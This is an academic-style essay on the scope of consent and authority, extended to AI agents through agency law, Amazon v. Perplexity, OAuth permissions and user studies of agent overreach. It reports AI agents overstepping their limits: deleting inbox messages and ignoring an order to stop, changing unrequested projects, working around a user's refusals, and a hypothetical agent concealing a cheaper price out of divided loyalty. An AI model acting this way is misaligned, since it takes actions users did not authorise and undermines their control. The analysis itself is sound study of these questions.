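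In Chadha's example, Aliyah tells Beau on Monday that if he visits his mother on Wednesday, she consents to his entering her flat on Friday. One could try to treat this as a restriction of scope, so that Aliyah waives only her right against the combined event of Beau's visiting his mother and entering the flat. She can do this only if she has such a right. According to what Chadha calls the Conjunction Thesis, she does: anyone with a right against *p* also has a right against *p and q*, whatever *q* is.

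Some philosophers reject this thesis because they think people have rights only over what they can reasonably demand, or what lies within their legitimate discretion. Aliyah can demand that Beau stay out of her flat, but his visits to his mother are arguably none of her business. If so, she has no right over the combination of his visits and his entry, and therefore no such right to waive. Yet she can plainly make her consent to his entry conditional on those visits.

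Chadha explains this by comparing consent with other speech acts. A doctor tells a nurse, "If the patient is alive in the morning, change the bandages." If this were an order to make sure the patient either has new bandages or is dead, the nurse could obey it by killing the patient. The philosopher Dorothy Edgington avoids this result by saying that the doctor issues the order only on condition that the patient is alive. Likewise, Aliyah consents only on condition that Beau visits his mother. So her permission can depend on matters over which she has no rights, but it still permits only acts she has a right to forbid.

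In 2011, an English court considered conditional consent when deciding whether to extradite Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, to Sweden over allegations of sexual offences. The court did not have to decide whether the allegations were true. It said that if a woman known as AA had made clear that she would consent to sex only if Assange used a condom, a jury could find that she did not consent to sex without one.

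Chadha treats a condition that a condom be worn as a restriction on the scope of consent, since a person plausibly has separate rights over sex with a condom and sex without one. Someone can break this restriction without deceiving anyone. In a fictional case, Amrit tells Bilal that she consents on condition that he wears a condom, and he doesn't notice that it has come off. Bilal acts without her valid consent, but whether he commits a crime also depends on the level of culpability the law requires.

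Chadha contrasts the Assange judgment with *R v Linekar* (1995), in which a sex worker agreed to sex on condition that the man pay her £25 afterwards, and he left without paying. The court held that her consent was legally valid. Chadha disagrees, arguing that if the sex worker had a right over paid sex as such, she waived only that right, and what the man did was outside its scope. If she had no such right, her consent was conditional and the condition failed, so she did not consent at all. Chadha suggests that the law should have separate offences for these two situations. Some lawyers describe the condition as the man's *promise* to pay. On that reading, he met the condition because he did promise, and her complaint has to be about deception.

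Murray (2023), in *Sexual Offences and Defined Consent*, objects to asking judges which facts belong to the true nature of a sexual encounter, because the answer is personal and contestable. Murray would let the people involved define the encounter, and holds that there is no consent to anything outside that definition. This gives them a great deal of control, but leaves open whether some conditions are unfair to the person receiving consent.

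In one of Chadha's cases, Agnes consents to sex with Barry on condition that she climaxes before he does, and she doesn't. If her consent can depend on this condition, Barry had sex with her without her consent, and he might even be a criminal if he knew that he was an unskilled lover. Chadha thinks this would extend the criminal law undesirably, but leaves open whether people can make their consent depend on any proposition they like.

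Given Bolinger's argument, it seems fair to hold receivers only to conditions that they can fulfil or check, and to treat other conditions as hopes. Linekar could have met his condition by paying, and Bilal could have checked the condom, but Barry can't know when he acts whether he will meet his condition, so he faces the same gamble as Beth. This limit would give a consenter slightly less control, but she could still refuse, or withdraw her consent at any time.

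### The wardrobe on the first floor

Lois moved from Chicago to Leeds last month. Her neighbour Callum has a burst pipe in his house, so before going away she gives him her key and says, "Put whatever you need to on the first floor." She means the floor at street level, as most Americans would, but in Britain the first floor is one flight up. Callum has noticed her accent but doesn't think about it. He carries a wardrobe upstairs, and although he is careful, its feet dent the floorboards.

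On the intention view, Lois has permitted Callum to use the street-level floor, though he doesn't know it. On the communicative view, she has permitted neither floor, because they never had the same one in mind. On the evidential view, the upper floor is outside the scope of her consent, because her accent gives Callum some evidence that she may not mean what a British person would, and he could easily have asked. The conventional view favours the local meaning of her words. They both know that she is American, but neither takes it for granted that she still uses the American names for floors, so the common ground doesn't clearly displace that meaning.

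| View | May Callum use the upper floor? | May he use the street-level floor? | Who bears the cost of the dents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | No, because Lois didn't intend it | Yes, because she intended it | Callum |
| Communication | No, because she didn't intend it | No, because he didn't understand her to mean it | Callum |
| Evidence | No, because he had reason to ask and didn't | Not until he has better evidence that she means it | Callum |
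| Convention and context | Yes, because that is what "first floor" means in Leeds | No, because her words don't refer to it | Lois |

Now suppose they arranged everything by text message and Callum had no idea that Lois was American. On the intention and communicative views, he must still pay for the dents. On the evidential view, the upper floor is now within the scope of her consent, so she must pay. That is fairer, because he had no reason to ask which floor she meant, whereas she knew that she was writing to someone in a country whose usage might differ from her own. On the conventional view, Lois must pay in both cases, which is too harsh in the original case because Callum could have prevented the mistake by asking.

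## Whether authorising an AI agent requires the same understanding and control

Suppose that Lois, before leaving Leeds, also asks Callum to sell her sofa. If he agrees a price with a buyer called Priya, Lois owes Priya the sofa and Priya owes Lois money, although the two women have never spoken. When Lois let Callum store things in her house, she changed only what he owed her. By asking him to sell the sofa, she gives him authority, which is a power to change her legal relations with other people. In law, she is the principal and he is her agent.

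### How authority differs from consent

In Hohfeld's scheme, consent gives someone a privilege, whereas authority gives him a power. Callum needs both to sell the sofa, since he must carry it out of Lois's house and make a contract for her. But he could have either without the other. If she lets him show the sofa to buyers but not agree a sale, he has a privilege to handle it but no power to sell it. Suppose instead that she tells Priya that Callum is handling the sale, but privately tells him not to accept less than £200. If he accepts £150 from Priya, he wrongs Lois by selling without her permission at that price, but the law will probably hold her to the sale because he had the power to make it.

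Neither consent nor authority lets a person waive someone else's rights. Lois can't release Callum from his duty to keep out of another neighbour's garden while he carries the sofa, just as Penelope, in Chadha's case, couldn't permit anyone to use Rex's pen. Priya has to pay because she agreed to buy the sofa, not because Lois authorised Callum to bind her.

Giving authority also leaves the principal with more to find out later. When Lois lets Callum store a wardrobe, she can picture roughly what he will do, but when she asks him to sell the sofa, she can't know the terms in advance because they depend partly on what buyers offer.

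### Who is released from a duty when the agent is software

Suppose Lois instead gives the job to an AI agent, software that can list the sofa, answer messages and accept an offer. Consent releases somebody from a duty, but it isn't obvious whom Lois's consent would release.

Lois is unlikely to be giving permission to the software. She can't release it from a duty unless it has one, and American law currently treats software as a tool. The commentary to the Third Restatement of Agency, the American Law Institute's 2006 summary of agency law, describes computer programs as instrumentalities of the people who use them. On this view, Lois uses the software but doesn't give it permission.

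The company that provides the software does owe her duties. If its servers receive her messages and bank details, she has a claim that it not misuse them, and she waives part of that claim when she lets it process them for the sale. A lawsuit that two Californians filed on 27 November 2026 shows how the scope of such a waiver can be disputed. IBTimes UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits* reports that they allege Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, kept sending the company the full addresses of pages they visited after they had switched off its access to their browsing history. No court has ruled on the allegations. The complaint is against Perplexity, not the browser, and depends partly on what the setting covered.

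If the software ran entirely on Lois's own computer and its maker learned nothing, using it would not release anyone from a duty, but she could still be bound by a contract to sell her sofa. So a person can authorise software to act without consenting to anything. This is a difficulty for theories that define scope by what a receiver understands or ought to find out.

The position paper *Agents Aren't Agents* argues that the legal roles also vary from one service to another. Someone who asks an airline's own AI agent to book a flight is at best a third party dealing with the airline. If a writer asks a literary agency to pitch her novel and the agency's software sends the pitches, the agency is her agent. The software can't be a subagent, because a subagent must be personally liable to the principal, here the writer, and put her interests above the agency's. The paper concludes that the only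 plausible legal agent is the company, which would then be fully responsible for what its software does. But it notes that providers often use their terms of service to limit what users can claim.

### Actual authority

An agent has actual authority to do what the principal has told him to do, and whatever is necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives. Under section 2.02 of the Restatement, this authority depends on what the agent "reasonably understands" the principal to have communicated and to want when he decides how to act. Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), a text for law students, distinguishes express authority, which covers what the principal directed, from implied authority, which covers what those directions require. For example, an agent who agrees to drive a parcel across the country has implied authority to buy petrol on the principal's behalf.

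Implied authority doesn't extend to every term of an authorised deal. In one of the casebook's examples, Paul hires Adam to buy first-edition gaming books for him. Adam may sign a purchase agreement, but the seller, an enemy of Paul's from school, adds a clause that sends any claim about the bullying Paul suffered there to arbitration. Adam has no authority to accept this clause, because a reasonable person wouldn't think that buying books involves giving up a trial over something unrelated. The casebook also cites a 2018 case in which a tax and estate planning lawyer signed an arbitration agreement in a hospital admission form, and the court held that the lawyer lacked authority to do so.

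If an agent knows what the principal means by an instruction, that meaning governs. Otherwise, he must read the instruction as a reasonable person in his position would, given the context and his fiduciary duty to act loyally for her benefit. The legal scholar Deborah DeMott, who led the drafting of the Third Restatement of Agency, argues that this duty should shape how agents interpret instructions. An agent shouldn't exploit a literal reading that he knows would defeat the principal's purpose. If Lois tells Callum to take the first offer for the sofa, and his cousin offers a penny, he can't defend the sale by quoting her exact words.

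This test resembles Dougherty's Due Diligence Principle. Both rely on evidence of what someone meant rather than on her private intention, so both can make her answerable for something she didn't have in mind. They also treat missing evidence similarly. Under the Restatement, a person has notice of facts that he has reason to know, or that he should know to fulfil a duty to someone else, so an agent can't protect himself by failing to look.

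But an agent has obligations that a consent-receiver lacks. A guest may use a summer house for his own pleasure, whereas Callum must sell the sofa for Lois's benefit. An agent's authority also depends on the principal's objectives and can cover acts that her words don't mention, while Dougherty's test is which acts the evidence suggests the consenter meant her consent to cover. The two tests will often give the same answer about petrol. Section 2.02 also contains no explicit rule that higher stakes require stronger evidence, although a reasonable agent would take the stakes into account.

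The comparison is harder to extend to software because section 2.02 refers to what the agent understands. Read literally, it would give no actual authority to an agent that understands nothing. A court could avoid this result by asking only how a reasonable person in the software's position would have interpreted the instruction.

### Apparent authority and ratification

An agent has apparent authority when a third party reasonably believes that the agent may act for the principal, and that belief can be traced to something the principal said or did. Lois may have to sell the sofa for £150 because she told Priya that Callum was handling the sale, and Priya had no way of knowing about the £200 limit. If so, Lois can claim against Callum for her loss.

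Consent has no close equivalent, since it usually involves only two people, but the reasoning is like Bolinger's about mistakes. The person who created the misleading appearance bears the consequences. Lois loses control over the sale even though she understood everything she told Callum and Priya.

If an agent acted without authority, the principal can ratify the act afterwards, and the law then treats it as though she had authorised it from the start. However, ratification doesn't bind her if she didn't know the material facts and didn't realise that she was missing them. Suppose Callum sells one of Lois's bookcases without asking, then tells her by text message. She replies "fine", thinking that he means the cheap pine one, but he has sold her grandmother's oak one, so she has not ratified the sale. If she had replied "fine, whichever it was", she would have accepted the risk of being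 wrong.

So the law requires more understanding to ratify an act afterwards than to authorise it beforehand. Lois can authorise a sale without knowing who will buy or for how much. This difference makes sense because nobody knows the terms before a sale, and Callum's duties protect Lois from bad ones. Afterwards, he can tell her what they are. The same reasoning should apply when an AI agent reports a purchase and asks the user to confirm it. If the report leaves out something important, the user's tap on "OK" shouldn't count as ratification.

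### Implied authority and alignment

Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, compare implied authority with value alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to human values. Both address the problem that nobody can list everything an agent should and shouldn't do. Suppose someone tells a human agent to send a document overnight for delivery by 10 a.m., spending at most $100. The agent may choose a $95 service over a $75 one if he has reason to think it more reliable. If he spends $150 and this exceeds his authority, he must pay the extra $50 himself.

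An AI agent has to fill the same kind of gap, and Riedl and Desai think alignment training makes it better at doing so. But an agent can still go wrong when circumstances change. They cite a shopping agent that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees. An implied instruction to get groceries at the best price doesn't settle whether to buy eggs at all when bird flu has made them expensive.

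They also find that computer scientists have neglected two parts of agency law. One is loyalty. Suppose a user wants an item for less than $500. Her AI agent finds it for $425 and for $450, and buys it for $450 because the agent's provider has a deal with that seller. She may never learn about the cheaper offer. The purchase is within her limit, which is a problem for any account of scope that considers only what the user asked for. The purchase is wrong because the choice served somebody else's interests.

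Disclosure is the other neglected part. An agent deals with third parties, who need to know that the agent has a principal, and who it is, before they can decide whether to do business. Riedl and Desai argue that the usual aims of alignment training (helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness) should be expanded to include loyalty and disclosure.

*Agents Aren't Agents* is more sceptical about the comparison, because agency law developed to restrain people who care about their money, reputation and freedom, and software has none of these to lose. Software also follows rules from the companies that train, host and adapt it, and these can override the user's instructions for safety. According to *Agents Aren't Agents*, these competing rules make undivided loyalty to the user impossible, and removing them would create an "AI henchman" that obeyed even illegal or harmful orders. This is a strong objection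 to calling the software a loyal agent, but a weaker one to Riedl and Desai's proposal, because a safety rule that stops an AI agent from breaking the law doesn't require it to conceal a lower price.

### Contracts that nobody has reviewed

Software can bind people to contracts they know nothing about. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts without human review. Under section 14, two parties' electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms.

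This removes the objection that there can be no contract because no human decided on the terms, but it doesn't mean that a user must accept whatever her software does. Section 14 leaves the terms to ordinary contract law, and a separate section attributes an electronic record to a person only if it was that person's act. The official commentary describes electronic agents as tools and says that people are generally responsible for the results of using them. It also anticipates programs that act autonomously, and leaves courts to adapt the definition of "electronic agent" to them.

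The act sometimes lets a person get out of a transaction if she made an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent and the system gave her no chance to correct it. But if her own AI agent misreads an instruction and then deals with a shop's website, it isn't clear that she has made an error of that kind.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

A user might authorise software to shop for her at a retailer that doesn't allow it. Perplexity's Comet browser has an AI assistant that can log into a user's Amazon account and place orders. The assistant takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers, and receives instructions for navigating the site. Amazon told Perplexity that it didn't permit this. It also objected that Comet didn't signal when the assistant was active. Such a signal would have let Amazon block the assistant.

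Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law, and a similar Californian law. A 2016 ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, was a useful precedent. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the court let Facebook revoke another company's access to its systems even though users had willingly shared their login details. In March 2026 a district judge temporarily barred Perplexity from using its Comet assistant on Amazon. She found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts with the user's permission but without Amazon's.

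The Ninth Circuit lifted the ban on 4 August 2026. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Smith (2026) concluded for the court that, on these facts, the user "accesses" Amazon's computers with the help of the assistant, which is a tool and not a person under the statute. Perplexity's servers didn't communicate directly with Amazon's. Smith also warned that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to criminal liability for switching the assistant on. According to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*, this was the first federal appeals ruling on whether AI agents acting for users may legally access online platforms.

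The ruling does not establish that a user's permission overrides a platform's refusal. The court thought Perplexity probably hadn't accessed Amazon's computers, so it didn't have to decide whether any access was authorised. It left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort, or under the same statute if it exercised more control over the assistant. Smith added that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

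Amazon asked the full court to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but the ruling stayed in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then relied more heavily on contract law. Later that month, it blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). Customers saw a message that access by an unauthorised AI agent violated conditions they had agreed to. Amazon also filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court.

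At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about the conduct of Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). On 1 December, a judge narrowed the lawsuit but let claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). The dispute over what a user's permission allows when Amazon refuses therefore continues.

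The theory of consent suggests that her permission can't be enough by itself, because she can release Perplexity from its duties to her but can't waive Amazon's rights over its own computers. She does have Amazon's permission to use the site as a customer, but that permission may not cover using it through an AI agent. If Amazon has clearly told her that it doesn't, all four views of scope exclude the agent, just as they exclude a Labrador that a host has expressly refused. The views are more likely to differ on a customer who accepted the conditions without reading them and has never seen Amazon's message. Convention may then extend her permission to the agent, since people already let browsers fill in their addresses and card details.

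Perplexity could object that Amazon has no right to control which software its customers choose. Amazon could reply that, on Chadha's account of conditional consent, a condition can concern matters over which the consenter has no rights. Amazon could then let customers use its site on condition that they do so without an AI agent. That would explain how a refusal could work, but it would not settle whether competition or consumer law should allow it.

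### A flight to Hawaii

Nadia, who lives in Seattle, tells an AI agent, "Book me a flight to Hawaii for next week." She has stored her bank card and passport details with its provider. The agent buys a $640 non-refundable ticket to Honolulu and gives the airline her passport number, which it doesn't need for a domestic booking. Nadia hadn't thought about refunds or her passport. The next morning, her employer cancels her leave.

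Buying the ticket is mainly a matter of authority, because it changes what Nadia owes the airline. Sharing the passport number is a matter of consent, because the provider had a duty to her not to pass it on without her permission. Philosophers developed the four views for consent between people, so applying them here extends them, especially to buying the ticket.

On the intention view, Nadia authorised a ticket, and her ignorance of the refund terms is like the patient's ignorance of where the syringe was made. If she had silently meant to exclude non-refundable tickets, this one would be outside the scope of her authorisation. She also never intended to let the provider share her passport number.

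The communicative view requires someone to understand Nadia's message. If nobody at the company read it, a strict uptake requirement would imply that she permitted nothing. A defender could say that the software's interpretation counts as uptake, or that uptake happened when she signed up and the company understood that she would use the service to buy flights. The second answer is better because it doesn't require software to understand anything, but it covers only the kinds of purchase that Nadia and the company both had in mind.

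On the evidential view, the agent should have asked about the refund terms. Suppose it is 80 per cent likely that Nadia would accept a non-refundable ticket, and a wrong guess would cost her $640. The expected loss from guessing is 0.2 × $640, or $128. If answering a question would bother her as much as losing $1, the agent should ask. But suppose the agent is 90 per cent sure that she wants a window seat, and a mistake would bother her as much as losing $5. The expected loss is then 50 cents, which is less than the $1 for answering, so the agent should choose the seat without asking. The figures are invented, but they show how the view can require the agent to ask about refunds without requiring it to ask about everything.

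On the conventional view, the answer depends on which practice applies. People who search for cheap flights expect many of them to be non-refundable, but a human travel agent would usually mention this before taking payment. There may be no settled convention yet for AI agents.

| View | Did Nadia authorise the non-refundable ticket? | Did she permit sharing the passport number? |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | Yes, unless she silently meant to exclude it | No |
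| Communication | Only if the shared understanding at sign-up covers such tickets | No |
| Evidence | No, because asking would have been easy | No |
| Convention and context | Unclear, because practices differ | No |

The answers about sharing Nadia's passport details change if she is flying into the United States from Vancouver. Airlines must collect these details from passengers entering the country, so sharing them is necessary to her objective, and a human agent would have implied authority to do it. Even on the intention view, she plausibly permitted it if she knew that booking an international flight involves giving passport details.

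Nadia may still have to pay the airline, which sold a ticket in her name, took payment from her card, and probably had no reason to suspect a mistake. Section 14 lets such a contract form even if she never saw the terms, and the commentary's view of software as a tool supports treating the purchase as hers. American rules generally give travellers 24 hours to cancel or hold a booking without penalty, but only if they book at least a week ahead, so the rules may not help with a flight next week. Her better complaint is against the provider, for spending her money on something she hadn't authorised.

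### The same conditions, stricter or looser

Riedl and Desai's comparison supports applying the same conditions to AI agents as to human ones. Instructions are incomplete in both cases, and reasonable interpretation can fill the gaps. Millum and Bromwich's minimal requirement for valid consent also extends naturally to software. If Nadia thinks the software will only list flights, she hasn't authorised it to book one. But she doesn't need to know how the model works, just as she wouldn't need to know how a travel agent thinks.

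The main argument against this answer is that a human agent's duties and liability make it safe to give him vague instructions. Riedl and Desai emphasise that software faces no such penalties, and *Agents Aren't Agents* adds that its loyalty is divided. The conclusion that users should have to understand or control more before an authorisation counts is a further inference from these premises, but it has some force. Nadia takes a greater risk with "book me a flight" if nobody is liable for an unreasonable interpretation.

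Requiring Nadia to understand more would still be a poor remedy. She can't detect a cheaper price that a disloyal agent hides from her, however well she understands the software. If she had to study every possible term before giving an instruction, she might as well book the flight herself. It makes more sense to put the extra demands on the provider, which can design its software to check with users before costly choices, keep to spending limits and disclose commercial deals. Bromwich and Millum's account of deception likewise places its demands mainly on the receiver of consent. Whether users read and use the controls that providers offer is an empirical question.

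Section 14 gives the best argument for looser conditions. If a contract can form when nobody has reviewed its terms, it seems Nadia needn't understand them. The Ninth Circuit's description of the assistant as a tool may seem to support this too, since people are often responsible for what they do with tools they don't understand. There is also a practical reason for looser conditions, since airlines and shops couldn't rely on automated orders if customers could cancel them by pointing to a private misunderstanding.

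These arguments hold for Nadia's relations with the airline, but they don't show that she has given the provider permission to do as it likes. Section 14 concerns how contracts form, and the Ninth Circuit expressly limited its ruling to access under the anti-hacking laws. A simple tool such as a kettle doesn't send its owner's data to anyone. When a tool's maker receives a user's data and helps decide what the tool does next, the user is dealing with another party, and what she has permitted that party to do is an ordinary question about consent.

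The conditions should therefore be looser between the user and the third party. Between the user and the provider, they should require the same understanding from the user and greater care from the provider. Nadia may then owe the airline $640 but have a good claim to recover it from the provider, unless she gave up that claim in terms of service she never read.

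## What users understand and control when they give AI agents permissions

Nadia gave permission in two ways. She typed a sentence, and she had earlier stored her card and passport details with the provider. She could also have set a spending rule in advance, or the software could have shown her the ticket and waited for her approval. People describe all four as giving an AI agent permission, but the four differ in what the user knows at the time and how much she decides.

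### Four ways to give permission

A task instruction is the simplest form of permission. *Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls it an "intent" and uses the same sentence about Hawaii as an example. A person who gives an instruction knows her goal but seldom the steps the agent will take. In another example, Diana tells an agent on her computer to clean up her downloads folder and free some disk space. The agent might also clear caches across the whole system, well beyond the folder she named.

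A standing access grant lets the agent into an account or folder until the grant expires or someone cancels it. Chen and colleagues discuss OAuth in an unfinished draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. OAuth is the protocol behind the screens where a person lets one app use her account with another. She approves a list of labels such as "calendar.read", and the agent receives a digital key that works for those items. These labels are called "scopes", but they mark what the agent can reach, not what she has permitted it to do. Lois's key let Callum into every room of her house, though she had told him to use only one floor. Similarly, an agent with the key to a calendar can read all of it, even if the user asked only about Saturday.

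A rule written in advance covers a kind of action, so the user doesn't have to approve each instance. For example, Bob sets up a routine in which his home's agent brightens the bedroom lights, sets the thermostat to 70°F and starts the coffee maker at 7 a.m. on weekdays. OAuth can list the devices, but it has no standard way to express "only at 7 a.m. on weekdays", so the agent or the devices must enforce the schedule.

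Finally, the software can pause before a single action, show the user what it is about to do, and let her allow or deny it.

| Way of giving permission | What the user knows | What she settles | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task instruction | Her goal | What the agent is to achieve | The steps and the terms |
| Standing access | Which account or folder she is opening | How far the agent can reach | What it will do there |
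| Rule written in advance | A kind of action | Whether such actions go ahead, stop or come back to her | Which future cases the rule will cover |
| Approval of one action | The details on the screen | Whether this action happens | Whatever the screen leaves out |

### Authority beforehand and consent to one action

Chen and colleagues use the example of a picnic to explain why access granted beforehand isn't enough. On Monday, Alice asks her assistant to plan a picnic for Saturday. It checks her calendar and the forecast and looks for a park. On Tuesday it needs further access, so she gets a prompt to approve "parks.book" and "calendar.write". The prompt doesn't mention Monday's request, the park or the price, and she can't easily tell it from a scam. The task fails if she refuses, but agreeing feels to her like "signing a blank check".

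When a person clicks "connect my calendar" and an approval screen appears a second later, she remembers why it is there, and OAuth relies on that memory. An agent that works for a day before asking for approval can't rely on it, because the user may have forgotten the context that would have made a short question clear the day before.

The draft therefore uses "Grant Layer Authority" for the permissions a user gives beforehand, such as authority to book parks. It separates these from "Execution Layer Evidence," a verifiable record, made at the moment of a critical action, that the user approved the action's exact terms, such as booking Sunnyvale Park on a certain date for $25. Chen and colleagues find that OAuth has no standard way to produce or check such a record.

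The record would do much to make Alice's consent public, since she and the park could both point to it in a dispute. It would be weaker evidence that she knew what she was agreeing to, because it would look the same if the screen had left out that the fee was non-refundable, or if she had clicked while getting off a bus. On a mental account of consent, even a complete record would only be evidence of her decision.

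When users grant access in advance, it can also be hard to tell who is using it. Charlie subscribes to a database of academic papers that has its own AI summariser. He may be happy for the summariser to process his saved papers but not for an outside agent to do so, or the other way round. Like Manson's motorbike owner, he can permit one and not the other. But OAuth has no standard label that the database could use to identify which of them is making a request.

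### Rules that send the decision back

An instruction alone may not restrain an agent. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) cites a Fast Company report about a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. She knew what she was asking for and said it plainly, so on all four views of scope the deletions were outside what she had permitted. However, she had no mechanism to make the agent follow her instruction.

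A rule that other software enforces might supply one. To test this, Yan analysed results from 113 US residents who didn't work in the software industry. Each supervised a fictional assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions involving an inbox, a trip to the airport and some tidying up afterwards. The assigned task required 11 of the actions. The other seven went beyond it ("overreach"), for example by buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

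One group approved or denied each action. For a second group, an AI model allowed some actions and referred the rest, including all seven overreach actions, to the participants. The third group first wrote four rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

The 35 people in the third group wrote 140 rules in total. They chose "ask" for 114 (81 per cent), "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. They therefore received prompts about most of the overreach during the day, and they approved two-thirds of it.

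| Design | Participants | Overreach approved when the software asked | All overreach that went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 34 | 96 of 238 (40%) | 40% |
| Review by a model | 44 | 142 of 308 (46%) | 46% |
| Rules written by the user | 35 | 133 of 199 (67%) | 148 of 245 (60%) |

The "allow" rules let only 15 of the 148 actions through automatically, and people approved the other 133. After statistical adjustment, the rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than requiring approval for every action and 14.5 points less than review by a model, though only the first difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

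The last column includes the actions that "never" rules blocked, and the approval rate is still higher there than in the other groups. The strictest people saw fewer prompts because they had chosen "never", but this doesn't fully explain the high rate.

A participant who clicks "allow" on reading her messages has, on the face of it, permitted it, even though her task didn't require it. These approvals therefore weren't breaches of consent. Yan assigned the task, so participants may not have minded actions outside it. All 31 people in the third group who saw a prompt about phoning the airport to confirm the flight approved the call, perhaps because they thought it was a good idea.

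People also acted against their own earlier answers, which is a better sign of trouble. Before the day began, they had said how they wanted an assistant to behave in eight examples. In 56 cases, someone who had answered "never" was later asked to approve a matching overreach action, and in 24 of those cases they did. They may have reconsidered or clicked without thinking, and the data don't show which. Theories that define consent as behaviour can treat both kinds of click alike, but on the intention view it matters whether the person really decided.

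Yan describes the popularity of "ask" as a gap between having a preference and committing to it. An "allow" rule resembles broad consent to a biobank, because it permits a whole class of acts that the user can't list. A "never" rule is a refusal, while an "ask" rule leaves consent to each act for later, when the user may or may not give it. Choosing "ask" is sensible for someone who can't foresee the cases, and it preserves her control as long as she uses it when the prompt appears. Yet 23 of the 35 chose it even for private information, where "never" would have blocked only overreach.

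The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but once Yan counted the time spent writing the rules, the saving in total time was too small to be reliable. Participants in all three groups said they felt in control, and their ratings did not differ reliably, even though the third group let more overreach through. A user's sense of control is therefore poor evidence of how well a design protects them.

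The study put nobody's money or messages at stake, and its simulated day lasted only minutes. Yan assigned people at random at first but later recruited more for the third group alone. An analysis of the original random sample gave a similar result, but that sample had only 16 people in the third group. The three designs also differed in several ways, so the comparison can't show that writing rules made people more willing to approve.

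### What specialists understand

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents, then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Most of the interviewees used coding agents, which edit files and run commands on the user's computer.

In the survey, 73 per cent of respondents said they fully understood what their agents did, and 24 per cent said they partly understood. In the interviews, where people could explain themselves at length, nearly half described their understanding as partial or absent. One interviewee reported understanding only the output and "only observable things". Of the survey respondents, 63 per cent also said they sometimes questioned whether agents did what they claimed.

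Understanding how an agent works matters less for consent than it may seem, because Millum and Bromwich's minimal requirement concerns what a user lets the agent do. The figures on permission requests are more worrying. Only 48 per cent said they read the requests carefully, while 34 per cent skimmed them and 21 per cent approved them by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee stopped paying attention because the requests all looked alike, and another complained of having to click something every ten seconds.

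Salerno and colleagues cite a report that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93 per cent of its prompts. At that rate, the provider can learn little from one more approval about what the user would decide if she stopped to think. The figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the requests may be harmless. But Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated clicks as a settled preference, since users may be tired or facing a deadline. On Dougherty's evidential view, this is a reason to give a routine click less weight, especially when the next action is riskier than the earlier ones.

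The practitioners distinguished between requests in ways that suggest they adjust their care to the stakes. Some 98 per cent were more willing to let an agent read than to grant other kinds of access, and 77 per cent looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. Asked what they would never allow, 62 per cent named access to sensitive data, 59 per cent email or other personal information, and 56 per cent full administrative control of the machine. Two-thirds were less likely to approve a request that didn't fit the task.

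However, these findings are self-reports, and Yan's participants also said "never" but then quite often clicked "allow". The survey's respondents were all specialists who volunteered and had an interest in the subject, and more than half were from Sweden and Brazil. We can't infer from their habits how Nadia would read a prompt about a flight.

Careful reading wouldn't solve another problem reported in the interviews. One practitioner gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project. The agent also changed other projects, which its access allowed but the practitioner hadn't asked for.

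Another practitioner refused several requests while an agent was fixing a fault. The agent then stopped asking and took a different route, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether that route respected the refusals. Like consent, a refusal covers some actions and not others, and here it was unclear which. Refusing to let an agent read a password file could mean only "don't read this file", which leaves other ways of getting the password open, or it could mean "don't do anything that needs my password". Several refusals make the broader reading more likely, and the agent should at least have asked before continuing.

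### Changing one's mind

People have much less control over what they consent to if they can't withdraw their consent. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 papers and systems that propose ways for users to set permissions for AI agents. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission after setting it, and two of those six allowed changes only between sessions. Two other systems learned from users' decisions during use but gave them no way to prevent or undo that learning. A user who allowed one email might have set a policy for later emails without knowing it.

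Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. These generally did better at letting users change their settings, but had some surprising gaps. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, they found no way within the app to revoke a session's access to a folder. New sessions started without the access, but old ones still had it when the user returned to them. The only remedies they found were the operating system's own controls, where available, and uninstalling the app.

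A user can withdraw her consent even if the software has no button for doing so. If she has told the provider that the agent may no longer read a folder, the permission has ended on any plausible view, and further reading wrongs her, even though the agent can still open the files. She controls what the provider owes her but not what its software does, which is the reverse of the usual worry about silent consent.

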